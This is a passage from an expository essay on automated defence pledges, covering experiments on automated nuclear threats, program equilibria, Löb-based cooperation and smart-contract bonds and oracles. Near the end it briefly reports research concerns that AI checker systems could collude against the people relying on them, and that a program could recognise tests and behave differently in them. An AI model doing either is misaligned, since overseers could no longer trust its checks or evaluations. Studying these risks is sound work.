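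Russia has made no comparable pledge. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) recommend a legally binding ban among the nuclear powers, but they admit compliance might be impossible to verify. A ban would mainly increase the political damage to a state caught violating it.

### Automation as a threat against the defender

A state that automated its nuclear weapons could use them to protect a conquest as well as to deter an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this possibility in *Delegating Destruction* (*International Organization*, January 2026). Their participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against the invading troops.

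In one version of the story, Putin would make the final decision to launch. In the other, Russian AI systems would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or the deployment of strike aircraft. The researchers asked participants how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed this red line, and whether they would support Britain crossing it with its allies. They also asked about the risk of a nuclear accident if NATO held back.

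In the running example's terms, Russia is A, Estonia is V, and Britain is D, one of several defenders with a treaty duty under Article 5. Russia has automated its threat in order to stop Britain from keeping its pledge. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that one could call this deterrence, because NATO has not yet intervened, or an attempt to make NATO abandon an existing promise.

The researchers ran three studies. The first recruited 800 members of the British public in September 2023 and showed each person one version. Its automated version stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They worried that this wording might exaggerate the difference, so they removed it and the matching sentence about Putin for the second study, with about 1,060 members of the public in February 2024. The third study, in October 2024, involved 117 Members of Parliament. Because this group was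 small, each MP read both versions, in random order.

The table shows how the answers changed when the threat was automated.

| Study | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Support for crossing the red line | Belief in an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: public | Up 12.3 points | Lower | Up more than 13 points |
| 2: public | Higher | No significant change | Higher |
| 3: MPs | About 39% in both versions | Down about 9 points | No significant change |

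In the first study, 20% of participants strongly opposed crossing the red line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not. Even so, between 42% and 47% supported crossing it. The researchers expected automation to increase general fear of Russia and support for military spending, but they found no significant effect on either. They suspect that any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed these attitudes close to their limit. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the research, also reports a third condition with a vaguer Russian threat. Participants found both explicit threats more believable than the vague one and were more willing to give in to them.

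Automation made the MPs less willing to fight without making them think a nuclear attack was more likely, which is puzzling. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it, and may have wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Or MPs may have thought that an unprecedented automatic threat would be an easier excuse for backing down. The study wasn't designed to separate these explanations. Reading both versions might also have alerted MPs to what the researchers were testing, although MPs trying to give the expected answers would presumably have changed their estimate of the danger too.

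The public's fear of accidents also complicates the result. In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO crossed the red line and by about 13 points if it did not. Taken literally, these answers mean that crossing the line added no more danger under the automated threat than under the ordinary one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might encourage the target to back down. That makes sense if Russia would then switch the system off, but not if the danger would stay the same.

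A nuclear threat can deter a defender even if the defender thinks the strike is unlikely. Take a determined defender that values V's safety at 30 and would gain 15 by fighting. If A threatens a strike that would cost this defender 150, a 10% chance of the strike is enough to cancel the gain. D's pledge, however, has to persuade A that intervention is at least 75% likely. The difference comes from the size of the threatened loss. D could lower the 75% threshold by threatening A with an equally large loss, but if A could strike back, D would have even less reason to carry out the threat.

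The experiment did not test verification, the hardest part of making such a threat. Participants in both conditions read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order, and those in the automated condition also read that the agencies had confirmed the system was on. The results therefore apply only to automated threats that have already been verified. In their later article, Schwartz and Horowitz consider verification extremely difficult. A state would be very unlikely to share the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it, and it would be tempted to claim falsely that it had such a system. They think that demonstrations, public statements and intercepted communications could make the claim more believable. They also argue that a threat can work without complete certainty, but their experiment did not vary how certain participants were.

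Their measured effects of 9 to 13 points, which they call "meaningful but modest", also come from answers to a hypothetical question. If a defender's automated pledge had an effect of the same size, it would raise A's belief from 0.65 to 0.75 or a little more, but it would not be enough if A's belief started at 0.5.

### How much veto a pledge can survive

People who study false alarms want a person to be able to stop the machine. In the running example, suppose D's program responds to every real attack, but an official vetoes a share *v* of these responses. D then intervenes with probability 1 − *v*. Since A attacks if this probability is below 0.75, the pledge fails if A expects the official to veto more than a quarter of the responses. At a 30% veto rate, for example, attacking is worth 32 to A and peace is worth 30.

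If A doubts that the program is really on, the program can tolerate less risk of a veto and still deter A. If A thinks there is a 90% chance that the program is on, and expects D to stay out if it is off, the highest tolerable veto rate falls from 25% to about 17%. With an 80% chance it falls to about 6%, and below 75% the program would fail to deter A even with no veto.

The official's task also matters. Petrov had to judge whether missiles were on their way. A president would also ask whether the war was worth fighting, and one who shared D's interests would block every response to a real attack. D could restrict the official to judging whether the attack is real, but an official who wants to avoid the war can always claim to doubt the sensors.

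Podvig describes an incident from the mid-1970s in which a technical fault sent a combat alert order to about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces. All but one recognised it as an error and ignored it. This is excellent protection against a false alarm, but an adversary who heard about it might wonder how many of the centres would also have ignored a genuine order.

### The cost of a false entry

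D loses 15 if it enters a war by mistake and gains 5 if it deters an attack, so one mistaken entry cancels the gain from three deterred attacks.

Suppose that without a pledge, A would attack in a given period with probability *a*, and that the program has a probability *f* of entering by mistake. If the pledge always deters A, D gains 5*a* from it on average and loses 15*f*, so the program is worth having only when *f* is below *a*/3. In a crisis where A is certain to attack without a pledge, D could accept almost a 1 in 3 chance of error. In a quiet year with a 1% chance of attack, the limit would be about 1 in 300.

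This is a good reason to activate the system only in a crisis, as the Soviet Union planned. D would also have an incentive to switch it on then, because before the attack D is choosing between payoffs of 5 and 0, whereas after the attack it would be choosing between −10 and 0. But A could strike before the crisis becomes obvious, and A has to see that the program is on. The tolerable error rate is far lower for nuclear weapons, and Podvig reports that Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

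False entries lower payoffs and also make deterrence harder. If D attacks A by mistake, A's peacetime payoff falls from 30 to 20, so the risk of a false entry gives A less reason to keep the peace. To be deterred, A must believe that D will respond to a real attack with a probability of at least 0.75 + 0.25*f*, where *f* is the risk of a false entry. A 20% risk, for instance, raises the threshold from 0.75 to 0.8.

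The next table combines the two problems. It assumes that A will attack unless D deters it, and that D's program has a 20% chance of a false alarm during the crisis. The official, where there is one, blocks 80% of false alarms but also some responses to real attacks.

| D's arrangement | Chance of false entry in peacetime | Chance of answering a real attack | What A does | D's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
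| No program | 0 | 0 | Attacks | 0 |
| Program alone | 20% | 100% | Keeps the peace | 2 |
| Official blocks 20% of real responses | 4% | 80% | Keeps the peace | 4.4 |
| Official blocks 30% of real responses | 4% | 70% | Attacks | −7 |

A good official more than doubles the value of the program to D, but a slightly more hesitant one leaves D worse off than having no program, because A attacks and D usually ends up fighting anyway. D would have to know its official very well to choose between these arrangements, and A would have to know the official just as well to be deterred.

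Better evidence would reduce the need for a veto, but it takes time to collect. Perimeter could wait for nuclear explosions because its purpose was to retaliate after an attack. D's purpose is to save V, which may have lost the war by the time the evidence is beyond doubt. If D acts earlier and is wrong, the loss may exceed 15, because D's entry could trigger the pledges of A's allies.

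## A defender whose program everyone can read

The Soviet designers kept Perimeter secret and left some discretion to the officers who ran it. Game theorists have studied the opposite arrangement, in which everyone can read a commitment and nobody can overrule it. In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program takes the other players' source code as input and outputs its owner's action. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) traces such games back to work from 1984. The standard version comes from Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), which also introduced the concept of a program equilibrium, a set of programs in which no player could do better by submitting a different program while the others kept theirs.

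### The pledge as code

In the running example, D could write its pledge in four lines:

```
if A attacked V and V had not attacked A first:
    intervene on V's side
else:
    stay out
```

A can then submit a program that takes D's code into account:

```
if D's program would intervene after an attack on V:
    keep the peace
else:
    attack V
```

With these two programs, A doesn't attack and D doesn't have to fight. The payoffs are 30 for A, 70 for V and 5 for D. If A switched to a program that attacked anyway, D's program would intervene and A would get 20 instead of 30. If D switched to a program that stays out, A's program would attack and D would get 0 instead of 5. Neither has a reason to switch, so this is a program equilibrium.

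All of this assumes that the program correctly detects who struck first, and that D runs the code it shows, which is hard to check in a real system.

The order of moves also keeps D's rule free of the contradictions that can arise when commitments refer to each other, because A acts first and D's program responds. When players act at the same time, the rules need more care. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) give the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both promises, since each shop would have to be $50 cheaper than the other. They solve this by making each commitment depend on the other player's commitment rather than on the resulting action. If each shop promises to undercut the price printed in the other's advertisement, both sell at $450.

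### Matching the text

Programs that have to read each other are most useful when two players would both gain from cooperating but each would rather let the other do the work. Suppose a second defender, E, joins D, and they decide at the same time whether to send troops to guard V. Each contingent adds 3 to each defender's payoff and subtracts 4 from its sender's. If both send troops, each gets 2. If only one does, the sender gets −1 and the other gets 3. If neither does, both get 0. Whatever E does, D gets 1 more by sending nothing, and the same is true for E, so without commitments neither sends troops. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the usual test case for program games.

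Tennenholtz's solution treats a program as both text and instructions. D and E submit the same program, which sends troops if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise sends nothing. The texts match, so both send troops. If one defender submitted a different program, the other would send nothing, and the defender that deviated could get at most 0 instead of 2.

Neither program has to understand the other, which makes this easy to run but very fragile. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a comment to one copy makes the other program refuse to cooperate, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Likewise, two governments that wrote the same policy in slightly different words would leave V undefended.

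### Simulating the other program

D's program could instead run E's program and copy what it does. It would then respond the same way to any two programs that behave alike. This also works on programs that nobody can interpret, such as large neural networks.

But E's program may do the same thing. To determine what E will do, D's program then runs E's program, which runs D's program, and so on without end, so neither program ever produces an action.

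Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this by giving the simulation a small chance of stopping at each level. With probability *ε*, the program sends troops without looking at the other program. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its action. If both defenders use this rule with *ε* = 0.1, each level of the simulation has a 10% chance of being the last. The chain has nine simulations on average, and the chance of more than 50 is about half a percent. The last program in the chain sends troops and each program before it copies that action, so both real programs send troops.

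The drawback is that the program sometimes cooperates with an opponent that gives nothing in return. If E never sends troops, D's program still sends them 10% of the time, so E gets 0.3 on average. E would get 2 by cooperating, so it has no reason to exploit the program.

### Proving what the other program will do

A program can also try to prove how the other will behave, without running it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) developed this approach for idealised programs with unlimited time. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study programs that must eventually stop searching. One of them, DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), checks whether any text of up to *k* characters is a valid proof that the other program will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Provided the proof system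 never proves anything false, no opponent can exploit DUPOC, because it cooperates only when the other program will too.

When D and E both submit DUPOC, both searches for a proof succeed if *k* is large enough, so both programs send troops. This may seem surprising, because each program sends troops only if it first finds a proof that the other will, so each proof seems to depend on the other. The outcome follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. Let P be the statement that both programs send troops.

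1. Suppose there is a proof of P short enough for the programs to find. Each program then has proof that the other will send troops, so both send them and P is true.
2. Step 1 follows from the code of the two programs, so the proof system can prove it. In other words, it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
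4. A proof of P therefore exists. Both programs find it, and both send troops.

The third step has a short proof. Logicians can construct a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then P is true". Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L is provable, and combining this with L gives a proof of P. The system can carry out this reasoning, so it can prove "if L is provable, then P is provable". By step 2, if P is provable, then P is true. Together these give "if L is provable, then P is true", which is what L means. The system has therefore proved L, so it can prove P. The original theorem sets no limit on the length of a proof. Programs with limited searches need a version that does, which *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* supplies.

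The same reasoning can lead to the opposite result. Critch and colleagues also describe a more trusting rule, CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection"). If D and E both submit CUPOD, a proof that neither will send troops would make both refuse. Löb's theorem therefore guarantees that such a proof exists, so both refuse and V gets no troops.

| D's program | E's program | Who sends troops |
|---|---|---|
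| DUPOC | DUPOC | Both |
| CUPOD | CUPOD | Neither |
| DUPOC | CUPOD | Only E |

Critch and colleagues had left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues settled the question in November 2026, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, with an argument from symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns DUPOC into CUPOD and turns every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must do opposite things when they meet. No program can exploit DUPOC by defecting while it cooperates, so DUPOC must defect and CUPOD must cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues also wrote their theory in about 159,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the lines.

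The limit on proof length matters even against very simple opponents. A CUPOD program that considers only proofs of up to 10 characters will cooperate with a program that always defects, because no proof that the opponent defects is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

A could face this problem when reading D's pledge, if D's code is too complicated for A to analyse. If A's program attacks unless it can prove that D will intervene, it will attack V even though D would have defended V. If it instead attacks only when it can prove that D will stay out, it will leave V alone. D doesn't choose which rule A uses, so it has good reason to keep its pledge short.

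Proofs may be impossible for modern AI systems. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, note that no general method can determine how an arbitrary program will behave, and that another agent can learn little from a neural network's parameters. They suggest writing strategies as ordinary code and using a language model to interpret it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) also tests language models in program games. But a language model's interpretation could be wrong, so it lacks the guarantee that protects DUPOC.

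### Reading a third player's program

D may need to read V's program as well as A's, because a guaranteed defence can make V bolder. D could reduce this risk by promising to defend V only if V's program doesn't start or provoke a war.

Text matching extends easily to this case in theory. In Tennenholtz's construction for many players, all players submit the same program. It specifies what each player does and how the others would punish any player who submitted a different program. For A, V and D, the program could have D intervene if A's program differed and stay out if V's did. But A would have to submit exactly the same program as V, the country it might attack, and D, V's defender. It is hard to see how the three would agree on one, and a single stray character in anyone's copy would trigger a punishment.

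Once there are three players, simulation may never end. If each program simulates both of the others, every simulation can start two more. With *ε* = 0.1, each program starts 1.8 new simulations on average, so their number tends to grow. Cooper and colleagues calculate that the process then has at most about an 11% chance of ever ending.

A program could limit the number of simulations by picking one of the other players at random and simulating only that one. This is enough in some games, such as a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where a program can punish everyone by refusing to cooperate and so doesn't need to identify who defected first. D does need to identify who started the war, because its pledge depends on it. Suppose D simulates V and finds V attacking A. V may be the aggressor, or V's program may have simulated A, found an attack and responded to it. D can't tell which from this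 one simulation. Cooper and colleagues construct a three-player game with the same difficulty, in which one player can punish either of the others but can't work out which of them deserves it.

They solve the problem by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. The list determines how many rounds of simulation there will be, and each program simulates all the players in the earlier rounds. The programs then stop together and produce a history that shows who attacked first. Many of the simulations are duplicates, so a program that stores its results needs only three new ones per round in a three-player game. DiGiovanni and Clifton use a similar technique to make programs stop at the same depth. They also point out that players could all take their random numbers from the same natural source instead of relying on a trusted party. A and D could therefore use this method without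 trusting each other.

Without shared random numbers, simulation can still support cooperation in games where each player's action changes everyone's payoff by a fixed amount, whatever the others do. The running example isn't such a game, because D's readiness to intervene lowers A's payoff by 40 if A attacks but doesn't change it if A keeps the peace. Cooper and colleagues show that simulation can fail outside this class. In their example, three pirates could divide 30 gold pieces equally, but any of them could try to run off with 14. To stop a thief, the other two must both hire a lawyer. With separate random numbers, they can't coordinate their responses well enough to make theft unprofitable, and no program that relies on simulation can keep the equal division stable.

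Proofs don't create a growing tree of simulations. The argument from Löb's theorem also works for three defenders that each send troops if they can prove that the other two will. But D's task is harder, because it has to prove which of two hostile programs would start a war. The results of Duclaux and colleagues also cover only two players.

A pledge that responds to an actual attack avoids most of these difficulties, because D's program can respond after identifying the attacker. The drawback is that the program can't detect in advance whether V is planning a provocation.

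### What else readable code makes possible

Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce a wide range of outcomes. His result is a folk theorem, the name game theorists use for similar results about repeated games. A player's floor is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself when all the others try to keep its payoff as low as possible. Any outcome that the players can produce by acting independently, and that gives each of them at least its floor, is the result of some program equilibrium. Kalai and colleagues extended this result in two-player games to outcomes that require a joint lottery.

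In the running example, A's floor is 30, because it can always keep the peace. D's floor is 0, because it can stay out if A attacks. V's floor is only 20, which is what it gets if A attacks and D does nothing. If V can also hand over part of its share to avoid a war, the theorem allows all but the last of these outcomes:

| Outcome | A | V | D | Possible in a program equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
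| Peace with the existing division | 30 | 70 | 5 | Yes |
| V hands over 25 | 55 | 45 | 5 | Yes |
| V hands over 50 | 80 | 20 | 5 | Yes |
| A attacks, D stays out | 60 | 20 | 0 | Yes |
| A attacks, D intervenes | 20 | 50 | −10 | No |

So readable code can support D's defence of V, but it can also support extortion. Suppose A submits this program:

```
if V hands over 45 and D's program would stay out:
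    keep the peace
else:
    attack V
```

V's program hands over 45 if A submits this exact program and nothing otherwise, and D's program always stays out. V is left with 25, but would get only 20 if it refused and had to fight alone. D gets 5 by staying out and would get −10 if it pledged, because A's program punishes a pledge by attacking. A gets 75, more than the 60 it could win by attacking. Nobody gains by switching programs, so this is an equilibrium too.

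V and D could both do better than giving in if they acted together. If V refused to pay A and D submitted the pledge, A's program would attack and V would expect 50 from the war. V could then pay D 16 for its help, leaving V with 34 and D with 6. Program equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by changing its program alone, so it doesn't account for this joint change. Bastianello and Ismail propose a stricter test for conditional strategies, in which no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together. They show that a stricter test is needed because, if contradictory rules give everyone the worst possible payoff, every outcome of a game with four or more players can be an equilibrium, however bad it is for some of them.

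Unequal results can arise even when the players start in identical positions. Kalai and colleagues describe a game in which two players can each fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one gives way, that player gets nothing and the other gets 10. The players' commitments can support a fair lottery over who gives way, worth 5 to each. They can also support a lottery that one player wins 80% of the time, which is worth 8 to that player and 2 to the other, the same as the other would get if both fought.

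The theorem gives no way to predict which equilibrium the players will reach. Kalai and colleagues expect players would need to talk beforehand to settle on the same one, as buyers and sellers do before they sign a contract. Talking is less likely to help A and V, who want opposite things. The equilibrium they reach may instead depend on the order in which they commit, as in a commitment race.

### When A can read only part of the program

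So far, each program has received the exact code of the others. In practice, A might know only which company built D's system, or how that system behaved in some tests. Duclaux and colleagues model this by replacing the code each program receives with probabilities for the programs its opponent might have submitted. A program cooperates if the total probability of opponents it would cooperate with is high enough. They call the required probability the caution level.

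A's decision in the running example has the same form. A refrains from attacking if it puts at least 75% of its probability on programs that would intervene. Suppose A has narrowed D's program down to four equally likely candidates, three of which would intervene, which is just enough to deter it. If A can't rule out a fifth, equally likely candidate that would stay out, the probability falls to 60% and A attacks. D therefore has to let A rule out most of the programs that would stay out, but it doesn't have to reveal everything about its own program.

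Duclaux and colleagues tested the effect of partial information in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the example of D and E. They used eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD and programs that always cooperate or always defect. They varied transparency from 0, where a program has no information about its opponent, to 1, where it can identify exactly which program it faces. They worked out the equilibria at each level. They also simulated populations in which the programs that had higher payoffs became more common.

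More transparency allowed more cooperation, and the change was sudden. In one set of tests, with a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 consisted of mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. At a caution level of 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, or 0.07 when the information came from similarities in the programs' code instead of their behaviour. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

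These thresholds depend partly on an unsolved problem about the length of certain proofs. The main results assume that some proof searches fail because the required proofs are too long. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still supports full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency, as the folk theorem suggests. The simulations add evidence about which equilibrium populations tend to reach. At full transparency, all populations made up of the eight programs ended in cooperation, as did 97.5% of those drawn from a larger set of ten.

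This is encouraging for D and E, who face the same choice and both gain from cooperation. It is much weaker evidence about A, V and D, because the experiments had two players in identical positions and no victim for one to attack or the other to defend. The experiments also didn't include a demand for tribute, so they can't show whether populations would settle on defence or extortion. Duclaux and colleagues see cooperation between programs as a possible danger. They worry that AI systems meant to check each other's work could collude against the people relying on them, and they suggest limiting what such systems can learn about one another.

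Their most relevant result for D is that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game without programs. D's pledge is vulnerable to the same kind of hidden change. Suppose A can't distinguish the pledged program from one that stays out. If A keeps the peace, D does equally well with either program, and if A attacks, D is better off by 10 with the one that stays out. A should therefore expect D to have submitted that one.

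Testing D's program on simulated attacks may not solve this. A program that can recognise a test could intervene in every simulated war and stay out of the real one. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing can deter this only if the program can't tell the tests from the real situation.

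## A defence pledge written as a smart contract

When D publishes a program, A still has to trust that D will run that program and not a different one. A smart contract removes this doubt because the computers that maintain a blockchain run the same code that everyone can read. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) explains that anyone can deploy a contract without permission by buying the tokens needed to run it. A contract can hold money, pay it out under set conditions and respond to other contracts. Its author normally can't change or cancel it after deploying it.

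But a contract controls only what is on the blockchain, so it can't send soldiers to V or observe an attack. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) finds contracts particularly suitable for investment decisions, where the promised action is itself a payment. D could promise this kind of help, such as money for weapons, and the contract would pay V automatically. If D promises to fight, the contract can only make it expensive for D to stay out.

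### Bonds and bribes

Suppose D deposits a bond of size B in a smart contract. The contract returns the bond if A does not attack or if D intervenes after an attack, and destroys it if A attacks and D stays out. After an attack, D's payoff is −10 if it intervenes and −B if it stays out, so a bond of at least 10 makes intervention rational.

In Schelling's example of the house buyer, the seller could pay the third party to cancel the bet. With a smart contract, no third party can cancel the penalty, but A can pay D directly. Once A has attacked, D loses the bond B if it stays out and 10 if it fights, so it would accept B − 10 to stay out. An undefended attack is worth 30 more to A than peace, so A will attack if the bribe costs less than 30. The bond must therefore exceed 40 to deter A. With a bond of 20, D would stay out for 10, and A would end up with 50.

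This assumes that D accepts the smallest bribe that covers its loss. D could ask for more, because its intervention would reduce A's payoff from 60 to 20. If they split the difference between the least D would accept and the most A would pay, a bond of 30 would be enough to make the attack pointless. But D can't easily prove in advance that it will bargain hard, so a bond of 40 is safer.

A could also put its bribe in a contract, so that D wouldn't have to trust A to pay. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies a leader who can commit both to a strategy and to payments that depend on the outcome. The best commitment is easy to compute in some of the games studied and very hard in others.

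V can use the same method to outbid A. If V deposits a reward R for D to collect by intervening, A has to pay D at least B + R − 10 to stay out. The bond and the reward must therefore total more than 40. V gains 30 from being defended, so it could offer a reward of up to 30, and D's bond would then need to be only slightly above 10. V would pay the reward only if A attacked anyway.

If a forfeited bond of 40 went to V, V would get 60 if D stayed out and only 50 if D fought. This would give V a reason to claim that D never came. Destroying the bond avoids this problem.

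The bond is expensive even if D never loses it. D would have to lock up 40 to protect something it values at 5. If it could earn 4% a year on that money elsewhere, the pledge would cost 1.6 a year, so it would be worthwhile only if the annual chance of an attack without the pledge was above 32%.

### Who reports the attack

D's bond needs an oracle, an outside source that tells the contract whether A attacked V and whether D intervened. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) compares two sales contracts that show when an oracle is necessary. The first is for digital goods. The seller publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the file, and the contract can check whether the delivered file produces the same code. The second is for goods that a contract can't inspect, so an oracle decides who is honest if the buyer and seller disagree. D's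 bond is like the second contract because an invasion can't be checked with a hash.

Oracles make mistakes. Suppose that after a real attack, the oracle has a probability *γ* of wrongly reporting whether D fought, regardless of what D did. Fighting then reduces D's expected loss of the bond from (1 − *γ*)B to *γ*B, a reduction of (1 − 2*γ*)B instead of B, so the bond has to be larger by a factor of 1/(1 − 2*γ*).

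| Oracle's error rate | Bond that makes D intervene | Bond that also defeats bribes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 |
| 10% | 12.5 | 50 |
| 25% | 20 | 80 |
| 40% | 50 | 200 |
| 50% | None | None |

The same factor appears in the second sales contract, where cheating costs at least the price multiplied by 1 − 2*γ*.

A false report in peacetime could be more dangerous. If the oracle wrongly reports an attack and D has a bond of 50, D gets −45 by doing nothing and −10 by going to war with A, so it would rather start a war than lose the bond. Any bond above 15 creates this incentive, including every bond large enough to defeat a bribe without V's help.

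A financial penalty has an advantage over automatic retaliation because the oracle doesn't have to be quick. An automatic system that sends forces must act while V can still be saved, but a contract can wait months before destroying a bond. D will still expect to lose the money if it stays out of a real war, and the delay gives the oracle time to correct a false report.

More time doesn't help if the oracle is dishonest. After an attack, a false report that D had fought would be worth 40 to A and 10 to D, so together they could offer the oracle a bribe of up to 50. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson et al., 2023) warns that intermediaries have an incentive to take bribes to misreport when no single participant can prove the cheating. An oracle would find it much easier to lie about who provoked a large invasion than to deny that it happened.

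D could use several oracles and follow the majority, but A might control most of them. *Game of Coding* (2024) considers how to collect data when honest reporters may not be a majority. The collector publishes a smart contract that sets out how it will use the reports, and an adversary then chooses what to report. Strict rules for accepting reports may not help D. If the contract rejected every report and returned the bond by default, D could stay out without losing the bond, which is what A wants.

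### Contracts as cuts in the game tree

A and V may also have contracts, and each contract may depend on the others. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach model this with a game tree, a diagram in which each branching point belongs to one player and each endpoint shows everyone's payoffs. A player that deploys a contract cuts off some of its own branches. It must leave itself at least one move at each of its branching points, and must make the same cut at points that it can't tell apart during the game. Two contracts with different code count as the same if they remove the same moves.

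In the running example, D's pledge removes the branch where D stays out. A large enough bond has the same effect, even though it leaves that option open.

The player who commits first has an advantage because its contract can depend on contracts that others deploy later. With only one contract, the model is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy before a follower responds. With two contracts, the leader can commit to a different response to each contract the follower might choose.

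Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give a procedure for finding every outcome that the leader, the first of two parties to commit, can force. It starts at the endpoints and works back to the first move. At each branching point, it keeps the outcomes that the leader can choose directly or that the follower would accept because the leader can threaten something worse.

If A commits first and D second, it works like this:

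1. At D's branching point, A can get D to stay out, because D prefers 0 to −10. It can't get D to intervene, because no outcome there is worse for D than −10.
2. At its own branching point, A can choose peace or an undefended attack. It still can't force a defended attack, because D prefers both of the other outcomes.
3. A picks the undefended attack, which gives it 60.

If D commits first, the steps change:

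1. At its own branching point, D can choose either to stay out or to intervene.
2. At A's branching point, D can get A to keep the peace by threatening to intervene, because A prefers 30 to 20. D can also allow an undefended attack. It can't make A start a war that D will join, because A can always get 30 from peace.
3. D picks peace, which gives it 5.

| Who commits first | Outcomes it can force | Its choice | Payoffs (A, V, D) |
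|---|---|---|---|
| A | Peace, undefended attack | Undefended attack | 60, 20, 0 |
| D | Peace, undefended attack | Peace | 30, 70, 5 |

Both players can force the same two outcomes, so the order determines only who gets to choose between them. A can secure its choice with a simple contract:

```
if D's contract rules out staying out:
    attack V
else:
    leave both options open
```

If D makes a pledge after reading this, A attacks anyway and D gets −10. Without a pledge, A still attacks but D gets 0, so D doesn't make one. Program equilibrium allows similar threats but doesn't predict which side will succeed, whereas here the order of commitment determines which one does.

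A contract can't launch an attack, just as it can't defend V, so A would also need a bond to commit itself to attacking. If D has pledged to fight, A gets 20 by attacking and 30 by keeping the peace, so A would have to forfeit at least 10 for backing down. V and D could then pay A to back down and lose the bond. Peace instead of a defended attack is worth 20 to V and 15 to D, so they could offer up to 35, and A's bond would have to exceed 45 for A to still prefer attacking. On these numbers, binding oneself to attack is slightly more expensive than binding oneself to defend.

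### The letters of last resort

Landis and Schwartzbach use a British practice to illustrate why order matters. Each new prime minister writes secret letters telling the commanders of Britain's nuclear submarines what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Retaliation at that point couldn't save the country, but the possibility that the prime minister has ordered it may deter an enemy.

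They then imagine that the enemy's spies can read the letters, and that the enemy has already ordered its submarines to strike if the prime minister orders retaliation. A letter ordering retaliation would cause the attack it was meant to prevent, while a letter forbidding it would leave Britain with no deterrent. If Britain could commit first, the prime minister could promise not to retaliate if the enemy made the same promise, and to attack immediately if it didn't. The enemy would comply, and both sides could recall their submarines.

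Secrecy protects the real letters from this kind of threat, because an enemy can't make its orders depend on a letter it can't read. D doesn't have this protection, because A has to know about D's pledge to be deterred by it, and so can also threaten D for making it.

A doesn't have to understand D's code. Landis and Schwartzbach point out that a threatening contract can require the other player to deploy one exact text. A could write a contract for D that rules out intervention and promise to punish D for deploying anything else.

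### Games that contracts can't change

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if giving the players contracts, in any order, leaves its equilibrium outcomes unchanged. The running example isn't resilient, because A attacks when there are no contracts but doesn't attack if D commits first. This lack of resilience is good for D, because its pledge is useful only if a commitment can change the outcome.

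For many other purposes, resilience is desirable. In the sales contract for digital goods, both parties pay deposits, and a buyer who falsely disputes a delivery loses theirs. This works well when the parties can only use the contract as intended, but a seller who can add a second contract can exploit the buyer. Suppose the buyer values a file at 100, the price is 60 and the deposit is 20. The seller uses the second contract to commit to sending the wrong file unless the buyer commits to disputing even the right one. The buyer gets 20 by complying and nothing by refusing, so the buyer complies and ends up with 20 less than in an honest sale.

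The seller gains nothing from this attack, so it works only if sellers are willing to harm buyers anyway. The version with an oracle is resilient, partly because the oracle might mistakenly rule for the buyer, which would make the attack costly for the seller. D's bond should be tested in the same way, with A's possible bribes included in the game.

Landis and Schwartzbach construct a game in which a third player can protect the target of a threat, but only by committing early. The first player threatens the second, relying on the third to respond in a way that hurts the second. If the third player commits first to respond differently whenever it sees this threat, the threat fails. If it commits last, it can't help, because the others know that carrying out its promise would then only make it worse off. An ally who wants to protect D from A's threats would likewise have to commit before A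 does.

### Predicting many contracts at once

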